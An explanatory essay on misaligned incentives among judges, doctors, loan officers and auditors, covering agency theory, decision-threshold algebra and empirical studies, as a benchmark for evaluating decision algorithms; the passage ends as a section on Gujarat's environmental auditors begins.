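# Misaligned incentives in human institutions as a standard for judging algorithmic decisions

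## The argument and the economics behind it

Incentives are misaligned when a decision-maker's gains and losses from a decision differ from those of the people it should serve. A surgeon who earns more by operating has misaligned incentives. So does a judge whom newspapers will blame if a released defendant commits a crime, but never for detaining someone needlessly. Economists and management scholars have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, mostly hoping to write better contracts. It also matters for the newer question of how to evaluate an algorithm proposed as a replacement for the surgeon or judge.

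In this debate, "algorithm" covers a points score that a clerk can add up by hand, a machine-learning model that finds patterns in past cases, and an AI agent, which is a system built on a language model that reads a file and acts on it. All of them make mistakes. The people who do the work now also make mistakes, some of which come from how they are paid, promoted and blamed.

Bail is the example researchers have studied most. In American courts, a judge sees an arrested person within a day or two and decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision should depend mainly on the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) review the records of both judges and the statistical tools that courts have adopted to help them. They state the general principle: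 "Humans set the benchmark for algorithms through their existing decisions." Misaligned incentives are one reason that benchmark may be low.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Judges, lenders, doctors, valuers, auditors and many other professionals make decisions on behalf of other people.
2. What these professionals gain or lose from a decision often diverges from what those other people gain or lose.
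3. The divergence makes the decisions worse than the professionals' knowledge and skill would allow.
4. An algorithm proposed for the same work would replace or alter these decisions as they are, distortions included.
5. The fair test for the algorithm is therefore the human under present incentives, and an ideal decision-maker is the wrong test.

This conclusion is weak in the sense that it commits a critic only to not demanding perfection. Evidence that a lending model turns away creditworthy applicants is not decisive until someone also counts the creditworthy applicants whom loan officers turn away.

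The five lines don't show that the algorithm is better. That conclusion needs evidence that the algorithm's errors do less harm than the human ones, and Ludwig and Mullainathan give good reasons not to presume it. They call the record of algorithms in American criminal justice disappointing. One review they cite rated the predictive validity of 19 risk tools in correctional facilities as moderate at best. In some places, decisions drifted back to the old pattern within a few years of a tool's arrival. They also warn against calling a tool a success on the basis of a single outcome. A tool may predict missed court dates better than judges do and still do worse on something else that judges rightly weigh, such as violence or fairness between groups. The companies that sell the tools also know more about them than the courts that buy them and may have different interests, so the second premise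 applies to the algorithm's makers as well. But Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the failures on careless construction, and they report that careful comparisons do find algorithms predicting risk much more accurately than judges.

The weak conclusion hardly depends on the premises about incentives. Even a judge with perfect motives would misread people, so it would still make sense to compare an algorithm with that judge rather than with an infallible one. The premises do add a prediction that human errors should lean in a direction an observer can work out beforehand, from who pays the decision-maker and who blames them. But if bad incentives cause the errors, better incentives might fix them, and then the algorithm should also be compared with people working under those better incentives. Much of the economics of incentives is about how far a better contract can correct such errors.

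### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

The standard vocabulary comes from agency theory, which Arrow (1984) sets out compactly in *The Economics of Agency*. An agent chooses an action that affects both the agent and another person, the principal. In the simplest cases, the principal first sets a rule tying the agent's fee to what the principal will later be able to observe, and then the agent acts. This arrangement is difficult only when there is uncertainty and the two parties know different things.

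Arrow separates two ways that can happen. Under *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and cannot infer it from the result because chance also affects the result. His example is the patient, who cannot check whether the doctor has been as diligent as possible, and cannot tell from the outcome because patients may recover despite careless treatment or die despite careful treatment. Under *hidden information*, the principal may see the action but lacks some observation the agent based it on, and so cannot tell whether it was the right one. Writers on insurance call these moral hazard and adverse selection, but Arrow thinks those names fit only special cases.

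The public faces both problems with a bail judge. How closely the judge reads the file is hidden action, and the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk is hidden information. Anyone can look up whether the judge detained the defendant, but outsiders can't see whether the judge thought the risk was 5% or 50%. The private payoff of a decision is what it is worth to the person who makes it, and the social payoff is what it is worth to everyone it affects, which in a bail case includes the defendant.

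Arrow acknowledges that the theory fits some cases badly. He observes that the relation between doctor and patient matches the definitions almost perfectly, yet doctors' fees in practice bear no relation to outcomes. He points to professional ethics, which doctors learn in training and which reputation and formal punishment reinforce. He also points to a range of social rewards and penalties that the models of his day left out because they dealt with money. An account of a judge's or a doctor's incentives therefore has to include blame, standing and re-election as well as pay. A professional can also face a badly misaligned reward and resist it, in which case the second premise is true of that professional and the third is false.

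### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in a 1975 article. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), collects cases in which an organisation rewards one kind of behaviour but wants another.

His medical case has the same structure as the bail decision. A doctor can err by calling a healthy person sick or a sick person healthy. Missing an illness brings guilt, embarrassment and perhaps a malpractice suit. Diagnosing illness in a healthy person is safe for the doctor, and it can also bring in income from patients who are unlikely to die suddenly and cause embarrassment. Patients want few errors of either kind, but doctors' incentives favour overdiagnosis.

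A cruder example comes from Broward County in Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. For the same examination, a psychiatrist received $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. The court-appointed lawyers earned $325 if their clients lost and $175 if they won. Of 598 proceedings that the county began and finished in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr clearly implies that the fees influenced the verdicts, but the 95% rate alone doesn't prove it. Families and officials may bring such proceedings mainly in clear cases, and he offers no county with flat fees for comparison. The case does establish that the incentives were misaligned, because the public fee schedule paid more when the person was found incapacitated.

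The claims department of a large insurance company unintentionally encouraged overpayment by judging the accuracy of its payments by the number of returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Annual raises did not correct this, since they ranged only from 3% for gross negligence to 5% for outstanding work. Employees lost the whole raise after three absences or late arrivals in six months, so the system encouraged attendance more than good work.

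Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple, countable standards. They overweight the visible parts of a job. Sometimes they are hypocrites who are already getting what they want. Sometimes a concern for fairness stops them from rewarding what would be efficient. Visibility is the most common cause in the professions, because a sick patient whom a doctor sends home comes back, while a healthy patient who takes needless pills does not.

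As an example of hypocrisy, he writes that in many American jurisdictions defence lawyers largely fund judges' election campaigns, while the law bars prosecutors from contributing. That would push judges towards leniency, the opposite of the effect that fear of headlines has in the bail story. Evidence from a given court would be needed to tell which pressure is stronger there.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that rewarding one goal while hoping for another can be sensible, because modern organisations, including some that he criticises, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. An analyst therefore has to know what the public wants from a judge before calling the judge's caution a distortion, and the public may want two things that conflict. Kerr himself adds that rewards do not decide everything. Some people do the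 job well with no reward for it, though he calls their employer "only a fortunate bystander" in such cases.

### One measured task among several

Formal work from the 1990s explains why incentive schemes like those in Kerr's cases are often hard to repair, even for a careful employer.

The older theory had a single task in it. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the field, sets it out. Output equals effort plus luck, and pay equals a salary plus a bonus rate b times output. The best bonus rate is

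b = 1 / (1 + r·σ²·c″)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² the variance of the luck, and c″ the speed at which extra effort becomes more burdensome. A worker who does not mind risk (r = 0) should have b = 1 and keep the full value of each extra unit of output. The only tension is between motivating people and insuring them against bad luck. Nobody games the scheme, because the employer can pay for exactly the thing it values.

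Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Both sides can be right, because a bonus can increase effort and also shift it from one duty to another.

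Their strongest result concerns a builder who remodels a home. The builder divides attention between things the owner cannot measure in a contract, such as care over detail, and something the owner can, such as finishing on time. The result assumes that a job done without care is worth nothing to the owner, however punctual, and that the builder will happily work a certain number of hours without a bonus, because some work is not unpleasant. If the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder spends every hour on speed, because an hour is equally tiring either way and only speed earns extra. The job is then worthless. If the owner penalizes punctuality instead, the builder neglects the schedule and also works less. With a flat fee, the builder is indifferent between the two uses of time and will follow the owner's wishes. The best contract of this kind therefore has no bonus,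 even for a builder who does not mind risk, for whom the older formula would have set the rate at 1.

The result helps to explain why so many professionals receive a flat salary. A flat salary removes the distortion that performance pay would have caused, but it leaves other incentives in place. A salaried judge can still be influenced by press coverage and may still face voters, and no employer controls how strong those incentives are.

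George Baker, another economist, worked out how to put a number on the distortion in a measure, and Gibbons presents a simple version. There are two tasks, with efforts a₁ and a₂. The true value of the work is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure that determines the bonus is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂². An agent who receives b for each unit of the measure chooses a₁ = b·g₁ and a₂ = b·g₂, and the bonus rate that yields the largest total surplus (value minus the cost of effort) is

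b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Suppose both tasks matter equally, with value weights of (1, 1), but the measure picks up only the first, with weights of (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 1/1 = 1. The agent puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. The value is 1, the effort costs 0.5, and the surplus is 0.5. If the principal could reward both tasks, the agent would put one unit into each, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. The best bonus rate available under the flawed measure therefore yields only half of the attainable surplus.

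In general, the fraction that survives is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. Here the angle is 45 degrees and its cosine is about 0.71, so half survives. The fraction is 1 when the measure's weights point in the same direction as the true values, and falls to 0 when they are at right angles, so that the measure is useless.

In that example the bonus only fails to motivate work on the second task. A bonus can do harm when the weights are reversed, so that only the first task has value but the measure also rises with the second, which might be padding a bill. The best bonus rate then falls to 0.5, and the surplus is 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. A principal who still set the rate at 1 would get a value of 1 for effort costing 1, a surplus of zero.

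Gibbons draws from Baker a warning that applies well beyond pay. It is tempting to call a measure good when it correlates closely with what the principal cares about. But a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may move together only because the business cycle moves both, and a manager who works for earnings alone will still neglect the long run. The test of a measure is what people do once their reward depends on it. (The same trap awaits anyone who picks a convenient proxy as the target for training a model.)

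If the principal cannot fix the contract, it can choose a different agent. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a theory paper that builds on Kerr and Baker, shows that firms can offset part of the distortion through their choice of manager. A manager who already cares about the badly measured parts of the job will not neglect them for the bonus. Replacing the human with an algorithm is a more drastic change of agent, and the firm still has to consider which parts of the job the algorithm favors.

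### How private costs move the decision threshold

Bonuses mostly affect how people divide their effort. Many of the decisions that people propose algorithms for are simpler. The decision-maker estimates a risk, then chooses whether to act. A little algebra shows how a misaligned incentive affects these decisions.

Let p be the probability that a defendant, if released, will fail, by missing court or offending. Let cD be the cost of detaining someone who would have complied, and cR the cost of releasing someone who fails. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·cD. Release is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p·cR. The sensible rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for classifying software in general, is to choose the option with the lower expected cost. Detention has the lower cost when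 p·cR is greater than (1 − p)·cD, and rearranging gives the decision threshold, the risk above which to detain:

p* = cD / (cD + cR)

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) covers the case where the doctor can also order a test first, and derives one threshold for testing and another for treating without a test. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), clinicians have not used the basic model widely because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. In that paper's restatement, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing H with cD and B with cR gives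 the earlier formula. The medical version also makes clear that both costs are net amounts. Jail costs money even when it holds someone who would have fled, so cR should be the harm of the failure minus what detention would have cost.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that detaining a person who would have complied costs society 1 unit, and that releasing one who fails costs 4. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose also that the judge feels the full cost of a needless detention, 1, but bears a private cost of 40 for a visible failure, which brings headlines and threatens the judge's career. The judge's threshold is then 1/(1 + 40), or about 2.4%. The table gives the expected costs for three defendants.

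| Defendant's risk | Release, cost to society | Release, cost to judge | Detain, cost to either | Best for society | Best for judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.99 | release | release |
| 10% | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.90 | release | detain |
| 30% | 1.20 | 12.00 | 0.70 | detain | detain |

The judge and the public disagree only about defendants whose risk is between 2.4% and 20%. The harm from the distortion depends on how many defendants fall in that range. It would be small in a court where nearly everyone is either very safe or very dangerous.

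The judge's decisions depend only on the ratio of the two costs. A judge who weighed failures at their social cost of 4, but a needless detention at only 0.1, would arrive at the same 2.4% threshold. Fear of blame and indifference to the detained person thus produce the same decisions, so no one can infer which of the two motivated a judge from a record of who went to jail.

The formula also applies to Kerr's examples. His doctor's fear of a lawsuit raises the private cost of missing a disease, and the extra income lowers the private cost of treating the healthy. Because of the fee in Broward County, an expert with no conscience and no fear of exposure would have gained $200 by wrongly declaring someone incapacitated. That makes the private cost of the error negative and puts the threshold below zero, so such an expert would find everybody incapacitated. Decision-makers' own values can shift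 the threshold just as money does. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, a patient who gives a treatment's harms twice the weight, relative to the disease, has a threshold twice as high. That shift is legitimate when the patient bears the harms.

The judge in the table estimates risk accurately. The judge's *ranking* of defendants from safest to most dangerous is perfect, and only the threshold is wrong. An algorithm that ranks defendants less well can therefore still make better decisions. In an invented example with the same social costs as before, 900 defendants have a 10% risk and 100 have a 50% risk. The judge can tell the two groups apart but, with a threshold of 2.4%, detains everyone. Of the 1,000 defendants, 860 would have complied, so the cost to society is 860. A crude algorithm that uses only the average risk of 14% releases everyone, because 14% is below the social threshold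 of 20%. Of those released, 140 fail, at a cost of 560. An ideal decision-maker would release the safer group and detain the other, for a cost of 410.

The crude algorithm does worse than the ideal but much better than the judge, even though it cannot rank people at all. Its advantage over the judge depends entirely on setting the judge's private penalty for a failure at 40. If that penalty were 8, the threshold would be about 11%, the judge would release the 900, and the cost would be 410, well below the algorithm's. The size of the human distortion therefore has to be measured in each case. The example also shows that keeping the same judge but reducing the fear of bad press would be an inexpensive alternative to the algorithm.

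### Skill and motive

People argued for replacing expert judgement with formulas long before machine learning, and on different grounds. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing trained clinicians with simple statistical rules as predictors of human behaviour, and the rules did better. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite later reviews that found the same on average across a range of applications.

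Farnam Street's *Do Algorithms Beat Us at Complex Decision Making?* retells a study from Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project*. Researchers at the Oregon Research Institute asked doctors to rate 96 stomach ulcers on a seven-point scale from benign to malignant, and showed them each ulcer twice without telling them. The researchers also built a formula that gave equal weight to the seven features the doctors had said they looked for. The doctors disagreed with one another, and every one of them rated the same ulcer differently at least once. The formula detected cancer better than the best doctor did, at least partly because it gave the same ulcer the same rating every time.

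Those doctors were rating images for researchers, not choosing treatments that patients could pay for or sue over, so a distorted reward is a poor explanation for their errors. It is also a poor explanation for the errors of the judges in Essex County, New Jersey, who recorded their predictions for 960 defendants in the late 1970s. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the correlation between those predictions and reoffending over the next 20 years was only about 0.2. Meehl's tradition concerns what people can detect in a case and how consistently they detect it, whereas the argument from incentives concerns motive and would apply even to a judge with perfect foresight.

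Poor judgment and misaligned incentives can occur in the same person, but they call for different remedies. Better information helps a judge who cannot tell which defendants are dangerous. It does little when a judge can tell but detains harmless defendants anyway, so an accurate risk score may not change that judge's decisions. Random error, which psychologists call noise, also responds to different remedies than bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The Oregon researchers had set out to imitate the doctors, and a formula that imitates experts can outperform them because it removes their noise, though it keeps their bias. An algorithm fitted to the past decisions of a judge who fears bad publicity would be more consistent than the judge and, on average, about as harsh.

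## Measuring what bonuses and fees do to lenders and doctors

To show that pay changes decisions, a researcher needs a change in pay that leaves the cases the same. Comparing a bank that pays commission with one that pays salaries isn't enough, because each bank chose its scheme, perhaps to suit its customers, and each scheme attracts a different sort of loan officer. Likewise, a surgeon paid per operation may operate more than a salaried colleague because of the fee, or because other doctors send that surgeon the patients who most need surgery.

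One solution is to find an employer or insurer that changed pay for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the cases. Economists then calculate a difference in differences:

effect of pay = (change among those whose pay changed) − (change among those whose pay did not)

The second term removes whatever would have happened anyway, as long as outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new pay. Nobody can observe whether they would have, so the estimate's credibility depends heavily on why one group got the new pay and the other didn't.

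### Bonuses for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a pilot scheme among small-business loan officers in New England at one of the largest American banks. The officers had always drawn fixed salaries. In January 2005, because of a computer system, the bank moved only about half of them to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the dollars an officer lent, a quarter to the number of loans and a quarter to the speed of decisions, and did not include repayment. The only check on quality was that officers lost the bonus if reviewers found fault with the underwriting of more than 5% of their approvals.

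The bank had two personnel systems left over from mergers, and it ran the pilot on one of them because that was easier. This split had no obvious connection with lending, although it was not random. In 2004, before the change, the applications handled by the two groups of officers did not differ statistically in loan size, credit score or risk rating. The records cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers over two years.

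Approval rates at the bank were rising even without the bonus. The bank approved 43% of applications in 2004. In 2005, officers still on salary approved about 51%, and officers on the bonus approved 59%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed an increase of about 16 percentage points to the bonus, although approvals rose about half that much among officers on salary.

After removing the general rise, Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that the bonus increased the number of loans by 31% and their average size by 15%. Officers on bonuses approved more than the applicant had asked for in 17.4% of their approvals, compared with about 3.5% for officers on salary. Decisions also came about three days sooner, in a process that usually took 40 days.

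The bank had wanted its officers to seek out new customers. Agarwal and Ben-David write in their abstract that the officers did attract new applications, but their own tests found no significant increase in the number of applications and no change in quality. This rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the bonus brought in a different group of borrowers, and means the officers were approving the same kind of applicant more often.

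Within a year, 4.2% of the loans made by salaried officers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 5.2% for bonus officers, a rate 24% higher. The average understates how risky the additional lending was. For every 100 loans made under the old scheme, officers made 131 under the new one, so defaults would rise from 4.2 to 6.8. If the original 100 borrowers still defaulted at the old rate, the 31 extra loans would account for the other 2.6 defaults, a rate of 8.4%. That rate probably overstates the new borrowers' risk, because bonus officers also lent more to people who would have got a loan anyway, and loans above the requested amount defaulted more often.

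The approved loans looked as sound on paper as before. Agarwal and Ben-David therefore attribute the extra defaults to reduced use of soft information, meaning what an officer learns from an interview and cannot easily put on a form. An officer's own risk rating of the applicant carried 67% less weight in approvals under the bonus, while outside credit scores carried nearly twice as much. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from defaults that the recorded data did not explain, because nobody recorded the soft information itself.

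They also rebuilt the bank's default model from its 2004 loans and tested it on its 2005 loans. It predicted defaults well among loans from salaried officers and not at all among loans from bonus officers. The failure was confined to loans that were larger than the applicant had requested or unusually large for that kind of borrower. This matters for any algorithm fitted to past loans, because the relationships in the data held for loans made under one pay scheme, and a new scheme produced kinds of loans that the data didn't include.

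In early 2006 the bank's risk managers reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank put everyone back on salary. Agarwal and Ben-David had no applications from after the pilot, so they could not check whether approvals then fell back to their old level.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In *Perverse Incentives at the Banks?*, Agarwal and Wang (2009) analysed what appears to be the same pilot and found 44% more loans and a 45% rise in average loan size, three times the later estimate. Defaults again rose by 24%. They calculated that the bank lost money on the scheme overall, and found stronger effects on loans that depended more on soft information. Younger officers on the bonus made more loans without loss of quality, which Agarwal and Wang attribute to younger people having more of a career to lose. Agarwal and Ben-David likewise found that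 officers with long service raised their approvals more.

A volume target can also lead to fraud as well as lax judgement. In February 2020 the Department of Justice announced that Wells Fargo would pay $3 billion over its sales practices. The bank had pressed employees for years to meet unrealistic sales goals, and thousands of them had provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without the customer's consent. According to a summary of the settlement by the law firm Paul, Weiss, staff forged signatures and moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts. The top managers of the branch network knew of such practices as early as 2002, and knew that the sales goals were making them more common, but the practices continued until 2016.

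The Wells Fargo case provides no measure of how much of the misconduct the sales targets caused, because it lacks a comparison group of similar employees without targets. It is better evidence of how misconduct can escape detection. Employees altered customers' contact details, which kept customers from learning about the accounts and kept the bank from reaching them for satisfaction surveys. An outsider who used those surveys to judge the quality of service would have relied on results that the sales targets had already distorted.

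### Pay that counts the bad loans

Banks can also reward officers for loans that borrowers repay. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tested this in India with working loan officers who averaged more than ten years' experience. The officers made 14,675 decisions on real past applications, and the researchers knew the outcomes of most of those applications. The researchers assigned the pay schemes themselves, so a bank's reasons for choosing a scheme could not bias the comparison.

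In the baseline scheme, officers earned a modest reward for approving a loan that the borrower repaid. A volume scheme paid for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid. A third paid more for good loans and deducted money for bad ones.

Under the baseline, officers approved 71% of applications. Volume pay raised that by about 8 percentage points. The rise at the American bank was similar, but the loans and sums of money were so different that the match may be a coincidence. The penalty scheme cut approvals of bad loans by 11 points, while total approvals fell by less than 4 points, and in one estimate hardly at all. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or about 3% of the median loan.

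Officers became better at telling good applicants from bad, whereas caution alone would have led them to turn away more of both. They improved possibly because they read more of each file. Of the ten sections in a file, officers on the penalty scheme opened 0.4 more than officers on the baseline when reading was free, and about one more when each additional section cost them three rupees.

Poor incentives can damage people's ranking of cases as well as their choice of threshold, because careful reading takes effort and people who gain nothing from it do less of it. The picture of a bail judge who ranks defendants perfectly and only sets the threshold in the wrong place is therefore too simple. Poor incentives also complicate comparisons with algorithms. An algorithm that ranks applicants better than a bank's loan officers may be outperforming people who would rank applicants more accurately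 if someone paid them to read the files.

Officers paid by volume also gave the same applications better internal risk ratings, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the main results and up to 0.3 according to the paper's introduction. Cole and colleagues could not establish why. Officers may notice fewer warning signs because they read less, they may not want to be on record approving a loan they rated as poor, or they may convince themselves that the loan is sound. In each case, the bank's own ratings improve even though its loan book gets worse.

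Regulators have often favoured delaying bankers' bonuses to discourage them from chasing quick gains. In this experiment, a 90-day delay undid much of the penalty scheme's benefit. Officers who had to pay for information bought about 1.2 more sections than the baseline group when the bonus was immediate, and about 0.5 fewer when it was deferred. The evidence that deferral made volume pay less harmful is only suggestive.

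The setting was artificial in some respects. The officers never met an applicant, the sums were small, and no one could lose a job over a bad decision in the exercise. Cole and colleagues still found signs that officers cared about their reputations, and even officers paid by volume did not approve every application. The researchers regard their estimates of such motives as a minimum.

Lending was also profitable under every scheme, with an average profit of $710 a loan, because the interest margin was around 30%. Volume pay led officers to approve more good applicants as well as more bad ones. A lender with plenty of capital might accept some extra defaults to get the additional good business, and the applicants would welcome the loans.

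### What fees do to treatment

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors a fee for each service, which it works out roughly as follows:

fee = national rate × units for the service × local cost factor

The local factor adjusts for differences in rents, wages and malpractice insurance. In 2005 the national rate was about $37.90 per unit, so a doctor would have earned $360 for an operation worth 10 units in an area with a factor of 0.95. If officials had merged that area into a larger one with a factor of 0.97, the fee would have risen to $368, about 2% more, for the same operation on the same patient.

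In 1997, Medicare merged its 210 payment areas across the country into 89, which tended to raise fees in the countryside and lower them in cities. In *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (2014), Clemens and Gottlieb used these changes to estimate how much care doctors provide at different prices. They found that a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care for Medicare patients, with the increase building up over several years. Most of it came from more intensive treatment, as the number of services barely changed. Federal budget forecasters had assumed the reverse, that doctors would make up for 30% to 50% of a fee cut by doing more work.

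Doctors responded to fees mainly in relatively elective procedures, such as cataract removal and colonoscopy, and hardly at all in dialysis and cancer procedures. We would expect this of doctors who care about both income and patients. A patient whose kidneys have failed needs dialysis at either fee, but a doctor can reasonably recommend removing a mild cataract this year or next.

Rural and urban medicine may have been changing in different ways at the time, which would bias the comparison. Clemens and Gottlieb allow for separate rural and urban trends and repeat the analysis on a restricted set of counties. They could not determine precisely what happened to privately insured patients. If doctors shifted time from them to Medicare patients, total care rose by less than 3%, or perhaps not at all.

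A response to higher fees is not necessarily a distortion, since the fees might have allowed rural doctors to offer cataract operations that their patients had needed for years. Judging the response requires evidence on whether the extra care did any good, like the evidence that default records provided on the extra loans. Clemens and Gottlieb studied patients with heart disease, for whom a 1% rise in fees brought 0.9% more care, and found no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and these outcomes would not show the main benefit of cataract surgery, which is better sight. The study is strong evidence that fees change what doctors do, but much weaker evidence that the additional care was wasted.

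### Patients who are doctors

Another approach is to study patients who are hard to mislead. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared mothers who were doctors with other mothers in well-educated families. Obstetricians who charge by the service typically earn roughly $380 to $500 more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, according to estimates cited in the paper, and a caesarean usually takes less time.

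Their model connects the fee to the decision threshold. Let z̄ be the level of medical need at which a caesarean becomes the best choice, π the additional profit from performing one, and p the chance that the patient would recognise bad advice. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery when need exceeds

z̄ − π(1 − p) / 2p

The threshold drops by 4.5π when p is 0.1, by 0.5π when p is 0.5, and by only about 0.06π when p is 0.9. A fully informed patient gets the right treatment whatever the fee. If surgery costs the obstetrician money, π is negative and the threshold rises above z̄, so poorly informed patients get too few caesareans.

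California made it possible to test both directions. About 15% of births there took place in hospitals belonging to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case runs its own hospitals. Nearly all its doctors were on salary, and the organisation itself bore the cost of surgery. The raw caesarean rates for first births between 1996 and 2005 were:

| | Doctor-mothers | Other mothers |
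|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals | 27.4% (2,766 births) | 29.1% (494,077 births) |
| HMO hospitals | 31.0% (520 births) | 26.1% (85,165 births) |

Johnson and Rehavi then adjusted for age, education, medical risks and other factors. Outside the HMO hospitals, the caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points, or about 7%, lower among doctor-mothers. All of the difference was in caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, where the rate was 11% lower. The rate of scheduled caesareans did not differ, so doctor-mothers evidently did not have a stronger wish to avoid surgery from the outset.

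Choice of hospital explains only a small part of why mothers who are doctors have fewer caesareans than other mothers. Comparing mothers within the same hospital shrinks the gap by about a fifth. In Texas, where the records name the obstetrician, the gap was still 6.5% among mothers who had the same obstetrician, though that estimate is only marginally significant. The Texas records also show that doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points lower than non-doctors, while the rate for doctors in other specialties was only about 1 point lower. This difference suggests that obstetricians weren't simply deferring to a colleague's status, which should have lowered the rate as much for dermatologists as for paediatricians.

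The comparison between hospitals bears directly on pay. After adjustment, the caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was nearly 5 percentage points lower in the HMO hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate for doctor-mothers was about the same in both. The estimate for doctor-mothers is imprecise because it rests on 520 births. The p-value that Johnson and Rehavi report is consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 4 points lower to 5 points higher in the HMO hospitals. Mothers also choose their insurer, so doctors might differ from other members of the HMO in ways that the records miss, even though the pattern held both among mothers who went to their nearest hospital and among those who travelled past it.

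Health outcomes suggest that mothers who were doctors received better care as well as different care. Outside the HMO hospitals, they had fewer serious tears and infections, and fewer of their babies needed a breathing tube. At the HMO hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had more tears and more heavy bleeding than similar mothers elsewhere, though they also more often avoided major surgery. An HMO saves money on every avoided operation, so its salaried doctors have incentives too, and their decisions can't simply be treated as undistorted.

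*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) looked beyond childbirth, comparing doctors who were patients with other patients in the American military's health system across a range of services. At best, the doctors did only slightly better at getting the care that guidelines recommend and avoiding the care that guidelines call low-value. If expert patients accept nearly as much low-value care as everyone else, doctors taking advantage of patients' ignorance cannot be the main reason for it. Pay may still contribute, since doctors can share their colleagues' habits and accept a needless test when they are the patient. But the 7% gap in caesareans is not a good estimate of overtreatment in medicine generally.

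### Changed judgement or changed cases

A change in the mix of cases is the most common false alarm in this kind of work. In an invented example, a hospital begins to pay its obstetricians more for caesareans, and its caesarean rate rises from 25% to 30%. Before the change, 80% of its mothers were at low risk, with a caesarean rate of 20%, and the rest were at high risk, with a rate of 45%. Afterwards, a neighbouring clinic begins to refer its difficult pregnancies to the hospital, and the high-risk share doubles to 40%. The overall rate is now 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% = 30%, although no obstetrician has changed any decision. The first step is therefore to count the incoming cases and compare their risk before and after the change, as Agarwal and Ben-David did with loan applications.

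A real effect of pay should also be largest where the decision-maker has the most discretion. Cataract surgery responded to fees and dialysis didn't, and the gap between mothers who were doctors and other mothers appeared in decisions made in the delivery room, not in scheduled surgery. If dialysis had risen as fast as cataract surgery, one could reasonably have suspected that patients in those counties were getting sicker.

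Timing also helps show whether pay caused the change. At the American bank, approvals jumped as soon as the bonus began and stayed high all year. Medicare's doctors responded over several years, which is plausible because they had to buy equipment and change how they practise, but the delay leaves more time for other causes to affect the results. The most convincing sign would be a distortion that disappears when the old pay returns. The American bank returned to its old pay in 2006, just after the available records end.

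Adjusting for risk can hide part of an incentive's effect, because the people whose decisions are being studied often write the records. Johnson and Rehavi left out diagnoses such as stalled labour and a worrying fetal heart rate because an obstetrician may enter one to justify an operation. In the Indian experiment, volume pay inflated the internal ratings, so an analyst who compared only loans with equal ratings would have mistaken part of the distortion for a safer set of applicants.

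## Measuring pressure from clients and voters on auditors, valuers and judges

Some decision-makers are paid the same whatever they decide, but still depend on people who care about the decision. A factory that dislikes an auditor's report can hire a different auditor next year. A lender can send its business to another home valuer, and voters can remove a judge. This pressure is harder to measure than a bonus because no contract sets it out and it rarely begins on a known date. Researchers have therefore looked for a second opinion from someone who doesn't face the pressure, or followed the same decision-makers as it rises and falls.

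### Auditors who work for the polluter

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution in wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

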